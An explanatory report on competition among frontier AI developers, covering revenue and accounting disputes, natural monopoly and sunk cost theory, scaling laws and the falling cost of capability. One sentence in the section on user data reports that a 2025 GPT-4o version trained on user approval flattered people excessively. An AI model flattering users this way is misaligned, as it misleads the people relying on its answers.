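# Market structure and incentives for frontier AI models: why competition among developers is hard to forecast

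## Frontier AI models as a business: what is sold, who sells it and how the market is measured

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies train such models and sell access to them to consumers, businesses and programmers. The largest US developers are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, which makes Gemini. Moonshot and DeepSeek are among the best known in China.

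It is hard to forecast how many developers there will be at the end of 2029, which ones, and how much they will earn, partly because informed people disagree even about the present. On November 26, 2026, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, called the frontier a "two-horse race" between Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, named Anthropic and Google as the two. The ranking also changes quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic first passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

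Competition among developers also matters outside the industry. A developer that fears losing its market position may spend less time testing a model before release, and a government drafting safety rules has to guess how many companies it will supervise.

### The layers of the industry

The industry has four layers. Chip companies, of which Nvidia is the best known, sell the specialized processors that train and run models. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google fill data centers with these chips and rent out the computing. Developers use that computing to train models. Application makers sell products that use the models, such as ChatGPT or the code editor Cursor. Users pay application makers, which pay developers for the models. Developers in turn pay cloud companies, which buy the chips.

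Few of the large companies stay in one layer. Google designs its own chips, runs a cloud, trains models and puts them into products that already reach billions of people. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and also supplies it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion over a decade on Amazon's chips and cloud. Amazon also sells Claude to business customers through its Bedrock service. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft a combined total of at least $269 billion for computing, according to its prospectus, the document it filed before selling shares to the public. All three companies also resell Anthropic's models.

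Developers also sell applications that compete with their own customers' products. Spellbook, for example, sells software for reviewing contracts. After Anthropic entered that market with Claude for Legal, Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra.

### How developers charge for models

A subscription gives one person access to an application for a fixed monthly price, usually with a limit on use. Claude Pro costs $20 a month, and heavier users pay $100 or $200. Businesses buy one subscription, or seat, per employee, and large businesses often also pay for usage. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

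Programmers mostly buy access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Software companies use it to build a developer's model into their own products. The developer charges by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one, and sets separate rates for input and output. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A request with 20,000 tokens of documents and a 1,000-token answer therefore costs five cents. An agent, a model that works through a long task by itself, may make 300 such requests while fixing a bug in a program, which would cost $15 before discounts for reused input.

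A developer's revenue can therefore grow much faster than its number of users. Sacra reports that Anthropic earned $26.3 billion from usage charges in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of its revenue, and the rest from subscriptions.

Google relies more on bundling. It builds Gemini into its office software, Workspace, and its cloud services, so customers get the model when they pay for the larger product. Advertising is a newer source of revenue. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and said in August that the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic has no plan to sell ads.

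Some developers release open-weight models, which means anyone can download and run the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Moonshot released one such model, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. The American company Fireworks runs Kimi K3 on computers in the United States and charges customers to use it, and Cursor built its own coding model, Composer 2.5, on an earlier Kimi model. The developer of an open-weight model can still sell access through its own API, but its customers can get the same model from other companies.

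### Some terms from economics

Research and training are fixed costs, which means a developer pays the same amount for them however many people use the model. The marginal cost is what the developer pays to answer one more request, which is mainly the cost of computing. The balance between these costs and revenue limits how many developers the market can support.

Market share, the part of a market's total that one company holds, depends heavily on which total is used. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 36.6% of US internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% Gemini and 5.4% Claude. Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI by revenue, however, because businesses that run agents all day spend far more than people who chat.

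The need for computing capacity can be a barrier to entry, which is anything that makes it hard for a new company to start competing. According to Rijo's (2026) report on its amended prospectus (*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), Anthropic had signed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases by early November 2026, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. A newcomer that wanted similar capacity would have to persuade suppliers and lenders to back it on that scale.

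A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as other people join. An assistant with many users attracts programmers who connect it to other software, and those connections help everyone who uses it. The effect is weaker than in a telephone or social network, because a chatbot's answers do not improve when a user's friends sign up.

A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time or quality by changing supplier. A bank that has tested Claude on its own documents and tailored its instructions to the model would have to repeat much of that work for a GPT model. Still, many companies buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them.

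### The developers in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI are the two developers whose revenue the public can follow most closely. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so its quarterly figures come from a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from press reports of what it told investors, collected in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The run-rate figures below are recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's is from *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026), and OpenAI's is from *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

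| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Latest run-rate revenue | $81 billion (November filing) | about $50 billion (end of November) |
| Sales through cloud partners | counts the customer's full payment | counts only its own share of some sales |

OpenAI's run-rate revenue was also about $50 billion at the end of September, so it apparently did not grow over the next two months, after a quarter in which it had grown by almost half. People familiar with the company blamed the weak reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2, and said that the November figure was 20% below what OpenAI had hoped for. The model's technical scores do not explain the disappointment. Parekh reports that the two companies' best public models have the same list price and both score about 174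 on an independent capability index from the research group Epoch AI.

Google's position is harder to measure. Its Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users, but Pejic points out that much of what businesses pay for Gemini is included in their Workspace and Google Cloud bills. Any separate revenue figure for Gemini would depend on how Google divided the price of those products. Among the other American companies, Meta develops the Llama models and SpaceX develops Grok, though Pejic judges that neither matters much in the market. Microsoft and Amazon work mostly with other developers' models.

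The main Chinese developers include Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company behind the Qwen models. Sacra describes the Chinese open-weight models as lower-cost alternatives that customers can adapt. The developers' revenue is a poor measure of how much people use these models, because a customer who uses Moonshot's Kimi K3 through Fireworks pays Fireworks first, and a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines may pay the developer nothing.

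### Why the revenue figures are not comparable

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell through cloud companies, but they record those sales differently. In an example from *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, which is gross accounting. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, which is net accounting. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. The choice depends on the company's role in the sale, particularly who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the service.

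OpenAI told investors and employees that Anthropic's method of counting sales through cloud platforms inflated its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic answered that it is the principal in these sales and so must record them in full. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, 龙's Chinese summary of Reuters reporting, includes both positions and the figures for a rough test. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through the Amazon and Google clouds, and Anthropic paid them about 16 cents of each of those dollars, or $351 million in all. Subtracting that money lowers its revenue for the year by about 8%. The later public filing puts the share sold through Google, Amazon and Microsoft at 48%, according to 星島日報's *Anthropic依賴三大巨頭* (2026). If the platforms' cut has not changed, the same correction takes about $1.3 billion off Anthropic's $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which still leaves it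 well ahead of OpenAI.

Converting OpenAI's figures to Anthropic's method makes a much bigger difference. In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had run-rate revenue of about $70 billion. OpenAI's own method gave $50 billion, and Mills's sources said the larger number was an attempt to restate that figure using Anthropic's method, for investors who wanted a direct comparison. If the restatement was right, OpenAI's partners kept close to 30% of what customers paid, and OpenAI was roughly level with Anthropic, which had announced $65 billion in July.

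There are reasons to doubt it, though. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* that the Financial Times attributed the discrepancy to a miscalculation. Investors who tried the conversion themselves concluded that they had too little information to do it accurately, according to Bloomberg, as cited by 董 in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*. So Anthropic probably leads, but nobody outside the two companies can say by how much. The uncertainty also affects other firms. When the lower figure came out in October, the Nasdaq fell 1.25%, and the shares of Oracle, Nvidia and other suppliers fell further.

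Even for a single company, run-rate revenue can mislead, because fast growth pushes it well above the revenue actually recognized over the year, meaning the amount that goes into the company's accounts. Suppose a developer earns $100 million in January and its sales grow 15% a month. In December it earns $465 million, which multiplied by twelve gives run-rate revenue of $5.6 billion. Its recognized revenue for the year is $2.9 billion. The run rate is nearly double that entirely because sales grew during the year. Anthropic recognized about $4.6 billion in 2025 while it was announcing run-rate revenue of more than $9 billion. In October OpenAI expected to recognize about $35 billion for 2026 and to end the year with a run rate of around $70 billion. Its run rate was still near $50 billion at the end of November, so the gap will probably be smaller than OpenAI expected, since the two measures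 converge as growth slows.

Companies also have considerable freedom in how they calculate run rates. Some extend a month's sales to a year, some extend a quarter's, and some add up contracts for the next twelve months. OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage based on recent data. Such a projection will be too high if customers cut back, and many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract to prevent them from doing so. Aswath Damodaran, a professor of finance at New York University, accepts either gross or net accounting as long as a company is consistent, but thinks the attention to run rates is misplaced. He thinks investors should ask how much these companies must sell to cover their spending and justify valuations above $1 trillion. Recognized quarterly revenue is a safer figure for comparing developers, though the difference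 between gross and net accounting still matters.

### Four views of where the market is heading

Some analysts expect one firm or a few to dominate, because the fixed cost of a frontier model keeps rising and only a developer with very many customers can cover it. Others expect models to become interchangeable and cheap, as rivals match each advance within months and open-weight models push prices down. A third group expects the owners of chips, clouds and distribution to share the market, since other developers must buy computing from them and often sell through them. Still others believe AI systems will soon do most AI research, so whichever developer is ahead at that point will improve faster than its rivals and widen its lead.

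## The view that one firm or a few will dominate

People who expect a concentrated market start from the large sum a developer must spend on a frontier model before earning anything from it. Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, made an early version of the argument in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). He concluded that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies, mainly those that are especially costly to develop and benefit from strong network effects. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, found a tendency toward natural monopoly among the most capable general-purpose models and expected intense competition among weaker ones. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, were more cautious because 14 companies had by then overtaken the original GPT-4, but they still saw strong pressure toward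 concentration.

The prediction includes the possibility that a few firms survive, not just one. Vipra and Korinek allowed for a small number of leading developers. In a later interview, summarized in *Key Legal Insights from Professor Tejas Narechania*, Narechania spoke of a natural monopoly or a natural oligopoly, which is a market with room for only a few firms.

### The cost of a second supplier

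A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Economists call costs in such a market subadditive. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, costs are subadditive when C(Q) is less than C(Q1) + C(Q2) for every way of dividing Q between two firms that produce Q1 and Q2.

In the simplest case, a firm's total cost is C = F + cq, where F is the fixed cost, c is the marginal cost and q is the quantity the firm produces. One firm supplying the market's total quantity Q pays F + cQ, while two firms together pay 2F + cQ. The second firm therefore adds F to the total cost, however the two divide the customers.

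Suppose research and training for a frontier model cost $10 billion a year, answering requests costs $2 per million tokens, and customers buy 5,000 trillion tokens a year. One developer can serve them all for $20 billion, or $4 per million tokens. Two developers together spend $30 billion, or $6 per million. If they sell identical models, each has a reason to undercut the other at any price above $2, and at $2 neither recovers its $10 billion. Eventually one leaves or they merge, and the survivor can raise its price. CORE Econ's *Unit 7 The firm and its customers*, a textbook chapter, states the general rule that when average cost keeps falling as output grows, only a few large firms can produce at a profit.

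Frontier models have roughly this cost structure. Korinek and Vipra list a large fixed cost for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each area of use, and a low cost of running it. They cite estimates that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million and that such spending grows about 3.1-fold a year. They write that simple extrapolation could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. Their own figures give about $350 billion in 2030, but very few companies could pay that either.

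Large developers also benefit from economies of scope, which exist when one company can make several products more cheaply than separate companies could. The same model can check computer code, edit a letter and plan a holiday, so a large developer spreads the cost of pre-training over all of these uses. A company that built its own frontier model only for lawyers would pay about as much for pre-training but have far fewer customers to cover the cost.

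High fixed costs do not always produce a monopoly. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point out that airlines and power plants also combine high fixed costs with low marginal ones, yet both industries turned out to support competition. One reason is that when a factory is full, a second firm may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the first firm could. This reasoning applies to data centers better than to models, because a developer that runs out of computers can copy its model onto new ones without training it again.

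Their stronger objection is that the fixed cost is small relative to the market. In the example above, a second developer raises total cost by half. If customers bought ten times as many tokens and F stayed the same, one developer would spend $110 billion and two would spend $120 billion, only 9% more. Many customers would accept that increase in return for a choice of supplier. Goldstein and Salib put GPT-4's training cost at roughly $100 million and cite speculation that GPT-5's was nearer $1 billion, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. Narechania had already conceded part of this point in 2022, noting that the fixed costs of software are modest next to those of a power plant and an electric grid, so duplicating them wastes less.

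Korinek and Vipra partly answer this by pointing out that published training costs usually cover only the final run and leave out the trial runs a developer needs to find a workable design. Goldstein and Salib themselves attribute the developers' losses mainly to spending on research, development and growth. A company must keep paying for that research to stay at the frontier, so the $1 billion comparison makes a second developer look much cheaper than it is.

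Some of the cost of frontier models has also shifted from fixed to marginal. Martens (2025), an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, described a move from mid-2024 away from expensive pre-training and toward cheaper fine-tuning and models that reason for longer before they reply. Developers pay for that longer reasoning with every request, so splitting the market between two developers does not duplicate the cost. However, Martens was writing when returns to larger training runs appeared to be falling, and spending on frontier models has grown enormously since then.

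These objections count against natural monopoly in the strict sense, but few real markets meet that definition. McNish (2026), in the *Vermont Law Review*, calls natural monopoly as economists now define it a "unicorn", easy to describe but absent from the real world. A market that doesn't meet the strict definition can still have room for only two or three firms.

### Scarce researchers, scarce data and the user-data loop

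A new developer needs experienced researchers as well as money. Korinek and Vipra argue that researchers prefer to work where they can use the most computing power, and that they learn from working beside other leading researchers. A newcomer has to pay extra to hire them away from the leading firms. Higher salaries will not quickly increase the supply of researchers, because the necessary experience takes years to acquire.

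Data may be a similar obstacle. High-quality public text is running out, and many owners now refuse to let developers collect their text. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's collection software. Google and Meta can train on material from their own services. But developers can increasingly make up for the shortage by using models to generate training data, though this takes more computing power. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026), a law journal article, concludes that regulators' fears about control of data are overstated.

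The more distinctive claim is that success with customers produces better data. The developer of the most popular model learns from users' requests and corrections where the model fails, then trains on them to improve it, which attracts more users. Narechania argued that the first application in a market gains an advantage because it collects recent, relevant data from real customers before any competitor can. A small early lead could then grow without the leader spending more than its rivals.

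Goldstein and Salib think that changes in training have mostly broken this loop. Since late 2024, reinforcement learning has been the main way to improve frontier models. Engineers build a practice environment, such as a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The model tries each problem many times, and training strengthens the patterns of reasoning that led to correct answers. Progress depends on how many good environments the engineers can build, and a developer with no customers can build them too. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that more user data always helps. In 2025 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o too heavily on users' approval, and the model flattered people so much that it was less useful.

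Korinek and Vipra had conceded much of this before the change. They wrote in 2024 that user data was not the main source of improvement, and cited work by economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can benefit more from new data than a leader if each additional batch improves a model less than the last. The loop could still return, for example if a model learned an electrician's work by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands, as Goldstein and Salib imagine. That training would need people, but a developer might have to pay them as teachers instead of collecting the data from paying customers.

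The market's recent history also suggests that the loop is weak. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, including spending on Microsoft products that used them. ChatGPT still had several times as many US users as Claude in 2026, yet Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue that year. Perhaps a loop operates within particular uses, so that Anthropic learned more from programmers using Claude than OpenAI did from a much larger number of casual conversations. Such a loop would help a specialist keep its lead in one use, a much smaller effect than the one Narechania described.

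### How a crowded market can tip

A market tips when early rivalry ends with nearly all customers choosing one or two firms. Korinek and Vipra describe how this happened with digital platforms in the early 2000s. Many firms imitated a pioneer because they hoped to be among the survivors, and all the firms lost money for years while competing for users. When investors would no longer cover the losses, most of the firms closed or were acquired, and the survivors raised their profits.

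Current competition is poor evidence against future concentration. According to Korinek and Vipra, the leading developers' prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of running their models. Prices could be that low because models are becoming permanently interchangeable, or because each developer is accepting low profits to outlast the others.

Some developers already seemed to be dropping out. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a developer that had raised more than $1 billion, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suspect that all three start-ups had realized how much the next generation of models would cost. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi examine the danger that a few groups of connected companies might take most of the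 market across the supply chain.

Korinek and Vipra accept, however, that network effects are much weaker for models than for platforms. They put more weight on habit, which makes users slow to leave a familiar product, and on a possible feedback loop in which a developer's best model speeds up that developer's research. Even among platforms, a large network did not always protect the leader. MySpace collapsed quickly once Facebook became popular.

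xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers evidence for both sides. Musk founded it in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model ranked third on a popular leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra took this as proof that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market. By December 2026, though, Grok, now part of SpaceX, was technically established but had not won many of the customers who would have to pay for its next model.

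### Why a bigger market may not hold more firms

Korinek and Vipra wrote that rising investment requirements reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support. They added that the market is growing too, and that nobody knows whether it will grow faster than the investment requirements. An older theory gives a reason to expect spending to keep up with the market.

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton distinguished two kinds of sunk costs, which are costs a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Exogenous sunk costs are set by technology, like the price of the smallest workable factory. Endogenous sunk costs are those where the firm chooses how much to spend. The main examples are advertising and research, which firms buy to make customers willing to pay more for their products.

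When the sunk cost of entry is exogenous, a larger market supports more firms. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) summarizes Sutton's model of this case. Customers spend a total of S, and N identical firms each receive S/N. Under the model's assumptions about competition, the profit margin is 1/N of the price, so each firm earns S/N² before paying its sunk cost, σ. New firms enter until S/N² equals σ, which gives N = √(S/σ). If entry costs $1 billion, a market worth $16 billion supports four firms, and one worth $64 billion supports eight.

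Firms can also spend on quality. Research costs a firm the same whether its product has a thousand buyers or a billion, but taking a tenth of the customers from a rival is worth four times as much in a market four times the size. So once the market passes a certain size, each firm spends more, and its rivals must follow or lose their customers. If the $16 billion market grows to $64 billion and its four firms each raise their spending from $1 billion to $4 billion, the market still supports only four firms. If they each raise it to about $7 billion, the market supports three.

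This is a stronger argument for concentration than high training costs alone. A fixed training cost matters less as the market grows, as the example with ten times as many tokens showed, but in Sutton's model growth drives the cost up. Even if a newcomer could raise the money and build an excellent model, one more firm spending at that level would leave all of them unable to earn it back. The theory does not predict which firms survive, so a change of leader, such as Anthropic overtaking OpenAI, is not evidence against it.

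Practice environments weaken the user-data loop, because a developer does not need customers to build them. They also give developers another reason to outspend each other, because spending on them improves quality.

Research on other industries supports the theory. Sutton studied food processing in Europe, where advertising was the main endogenous cost. Symeonidis studied British manufacturing and found that larger markets were less concentrated where sunk costs were exogenous, but that this relationship did not hold in industries that spent heavily on research or advertising. Symeonidis also found that tougher price competition made industries more concentrated. In AI, OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% within 18 months of releasing GPT-4, and price cuts on that scale may reduce the number of firms that can afford to stay in the market.

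Anthropic signed roughly $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases as its revenue multiplied, as one would expect from Sutton's theory. This total is an imperfect measure of sunk investment in quality, because only spending on research and training counts as such, and the same computers that train models also answer customers' requests.

The number of firms that remain depends on how steeply costs rise with quality. In Ford and Stern's numerical example, doubling quality eventually costs about four times as much. As the market grows, the number of firms peaks at just over three and then falls toward 2.6. Goldstein and Salib stress that costs rise much more steeply in AI, where doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing. If doubling quality multiplied its cost by 100, the same equations would give about five firms in a very large market, and if it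 multiplied the cost by 1,000, nearly seven. But quality in Ford and Stern's model means what customers will pay for, which can rise much faster than a test score. An agent that finishes a job may be worth far more than one that does most of it and needs a programmer to do the rest.

Concentration of this kind does not necessarily leave customers worse off. Ford and Stern find that prices rise as the number of firms falls, but that quality generally rises by more, so customers get better value for each dollar. They assume that firms continue to compete on quality, which a single remaining firm would have less reason to do.

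The argument is weakest where customers want different things. If everyone agrees on which model is best, the developer that spends most can attract them all. If some prefer Claude for programming and others prefer ChatGPT for mathematics, a developer can keep its own customers while spending less than the leader. Researchers at RAND, a US research organization, examined whether the product was homogeneous, meaning the same whoever sells it, in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024). They also examined economies of scale and scope, sunk costs and network effects. Their work predates the shift to reinforcement learning, but homogeneity is easier to check now. OpenAI's revenue stalled in late 2026 even though its best model matched Anthropic's on list price and measured capability, so buyers evidently saw differences that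 the scores didn't measure.

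## The view that models will become interchangeable and cheap

Some people argue that if a competitor can match the best model within months for a fraction of its cost, customers can buy the same capability from several sellers, and competition pushes the price down toward the cost of running the model. Models would then be commodities, like coal or paper. A well-known Google memo argued in April 2023 that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) says this has become the main argument against the high valuations of AI developers.

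### Goldstein and Salib's argument

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, make the fullest case for this view. They argue from the premises that a model's fixed cost is small compared with total demand and that developers no longer depend on user data.

A rival can also avoid most of the cost of a frontier model by waiting some months and then training one that is nearly as good. The leader can therefore charge a high price only for tasks that no open-weight model can do, and only until a follower catches up.

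Goldstein and Salib ask what would have happened to the railroads if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months. A few years after the first line opened, a competitor could have built another for much less, and the waste from having two lines would have been small. The same reasoning applies to the earlier example, in which a second developer added $10 billion to a total cost of $20 billion. If the second developer waited two years and only wanted to match the first one's old model, it would add $1.25 billion.

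The argument depends on two technical premises, that a slightly worse model costs far less to train and that the computing needed for any given capability keeps falling.

### How much worse a cheaper model is

Researchers measure a language model's error by its loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that loss follows a power law in computing:

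L = (k/C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the computing used in training and k is a constant. A model trained with a tenth of the computing has a 12% higher loss (10^0.05 ≈ 1.12), and one trained with a hundredth has a 26% higher loss. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, a 2026 paper that surveys this research, reports that nearly all studies that fit a formula of this kind find an exponent near 0.05.

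However, no model can predict text perfectly, because a passage can often continue in several ways. Many researchers therefore add a floor to the formula. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7, where 1.7 is the floor. For a model trained with 10^25 arithmetic operations, cutting the computation to a tenth raises the total loss by only about 3% but raises the part above the floor by 43%. If the part above the floor is what matters to customers, the cheaper model is noticeably worse.

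Gundlach and colleagues used this formula to compare a developer that spends the same amount every year with a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year. Better chips and algorithms help both, so even the fixed budget buys about four times as much effective computing each year as it did the year before. The gap in loss between the two developers widens at first, then narrows as the leader approaches the floor. It peaks a little over three years after the fixed budget was last enough to train a leading model. With an older exponent close to Kaplan's, it peaks after about ten years.

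The researchers' market data partly supported this view. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, models that cost between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens closed much of the gap with the best model at any price. When the researchers compared models by size instead, the result was inconclusive.

They were also unsure whether the prediction applies to models trained with reinforcement learning, which can acquire skills not found in human text. This is a difficulty for Goldstein and Salib, who stress the shift to reinforcement learning but take their scaling law from studies of pre-training.

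### How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

Goldstein and Salib take their rate of decline from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who analyzed about 230 models released between 2012 and 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was roughly 5 to 14 months, which puts the later cost between $36 million and $305 million.

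The latest estimate comes from Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which pooled four estimates in October 2026 and found that efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, so the computing needed halves every nine months. The main estimate in the pool measures the fall in computing needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, so the result is only a rough guide to training costs. The 2.5-fold rate is close to the rate of about threefold a year that *The Price of Progress* (2025) inferred from the prices of open models.

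Others think the decline is much faster. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, estimates sixtyfold a year. The table applies each rate to a model that first cost $1 billion to train.

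| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing | Cost after six months | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | $630 million | $160 million |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | $595 million | $125 million |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | $320 million | $10 million |
| MIRI | 60-fold | $130 million | $0.3 million |

Goldstein and Salib write that a model as good as the best one is cheap to train six months later. But at the rate of decline they cite, waiting six months saves only 40%. A follower that also accepted a 12% higher loss could use a tenth of the remaining computing and pay about $60 million, but its model would be worse. Their claim therefore holds only if the decline is much faster or followers can save money in some other way.

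The estimates differ so much partly because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used, so some trend lines are based on only a few models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports estimates ranging from twofold to 400-fold a year from comparisons of individual models, and describes this method as quite unreliable.

A small follower may also gain less than the average from better algorithms. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and both help more in larger training runs. One was the transformer, the design behind current language models. In small experiments that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design at one scale, and 26 times as efficient when training used 30 times as much computing.

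*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the minimum computing needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold. At the frontier, however, the amount of computing explained 80 to 90% of the differences in performance. There is therefore strong evidence that old capabilities become cheap, but matching a recent leader still takes computing on a similar scale.

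### Whether followers depend on leaders

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also lowers costs. Estimates of falling costs usually count the computing used to train the smaller model but not the computing used to train the stronger one. Some of the apparent progress may therefore be possible only because a leading developer has already paid for a better model.

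Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) roughly estimates that distillation reduces the computing a follower needs several-fold, which is probably too little to make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing. The evidence is thin. For example, Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. A follower that relies on distillation also needs continued access to better models. Leaders could restrict those models to chosen customers, but they would have to decide whether slowing their rivals was worth the lost sales.

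Followers can also learn by hiring researchers from the leaders, and a company that knows something is possible can often work out how to do it. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, and a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one developer jumps ahead and others copy the advance. But leaders also learn from followers, especially when followers publish their models. Shared ideas make everyone more efficient, so a company with ten times the computing power keeps most of its advantage.

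### When small errors matter

A model that makes slightly more mistakes may be much less useful for long tasks. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, revisit the prediction that models converge; the team includes all three authors of the earlier paper. Suppose that a task consists of n steps, that the model fails at each step with probability ε, and that one failure ruins the task. The longest task it can finish with probability q is then about

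n = −ln(q)/ε

A model with a 1% error rate per step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. With a 0.1% error rate, it has the same chance of finishing a 693-step task. The improvement may hardly matter to a programmer who checks every step, but one who wants to leave the model alone all day can give it tasks ten times as long.

If a model's error rate is proportional to its loss above the irreducible floor, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing makes 43% more errors. On tasks that the leader finishes half the time, the follower succeeds 37% of the time. A customer might accept the lower success rate if the price is low enough.

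But the gap grows if the leader's spending keeps growing faster than its rivals'. With the figures from Gundlach and colleagues, the longest task the leader can handle grows by about 22% a year relative to that of a developer with a fixed budget, and is 2.7 times as long after five years. Both models' error rates approach zero, so they become nearly equal on short tasks even as the gap on long tasks widens.

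A short delay may have an even larger practical effect. Tadepalli cites measurements showing that the length of software and research tasks the best models can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months in 2026. If that lag also applies to task length, the best open model can handle tasks roughly half as long as those the best closed model can handle.

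For many jobs, however, improvements stop mattering past a certain point. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where a cheap phone can now beat the world champion. Better engines exist, but someone who only wants to beat people has no reason to pay for one. Fogelson and colleagues expect frontier developers to keep their advantage in some uses and lose it in others. A company that sorts invoices can switch to a cheaper model once its errors are rare enough, while a drug company may always want the model that can carry a research project furthest.

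### Paying for the newest model

If customers regarded models as interchangeable, they would not pay much extra for a closed one. Nicolas finds that on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to many models, closed models cost 6.2 times as much per token as open ones in October 2026. Closed models accounted for only three in ten paid tokens but 72% of spending. The price ratio had been 4.3 in January, so it rose while prices fell. However, these averages cover models of different sizes used for different work, so they overstate how much extra customers pay for the same job.

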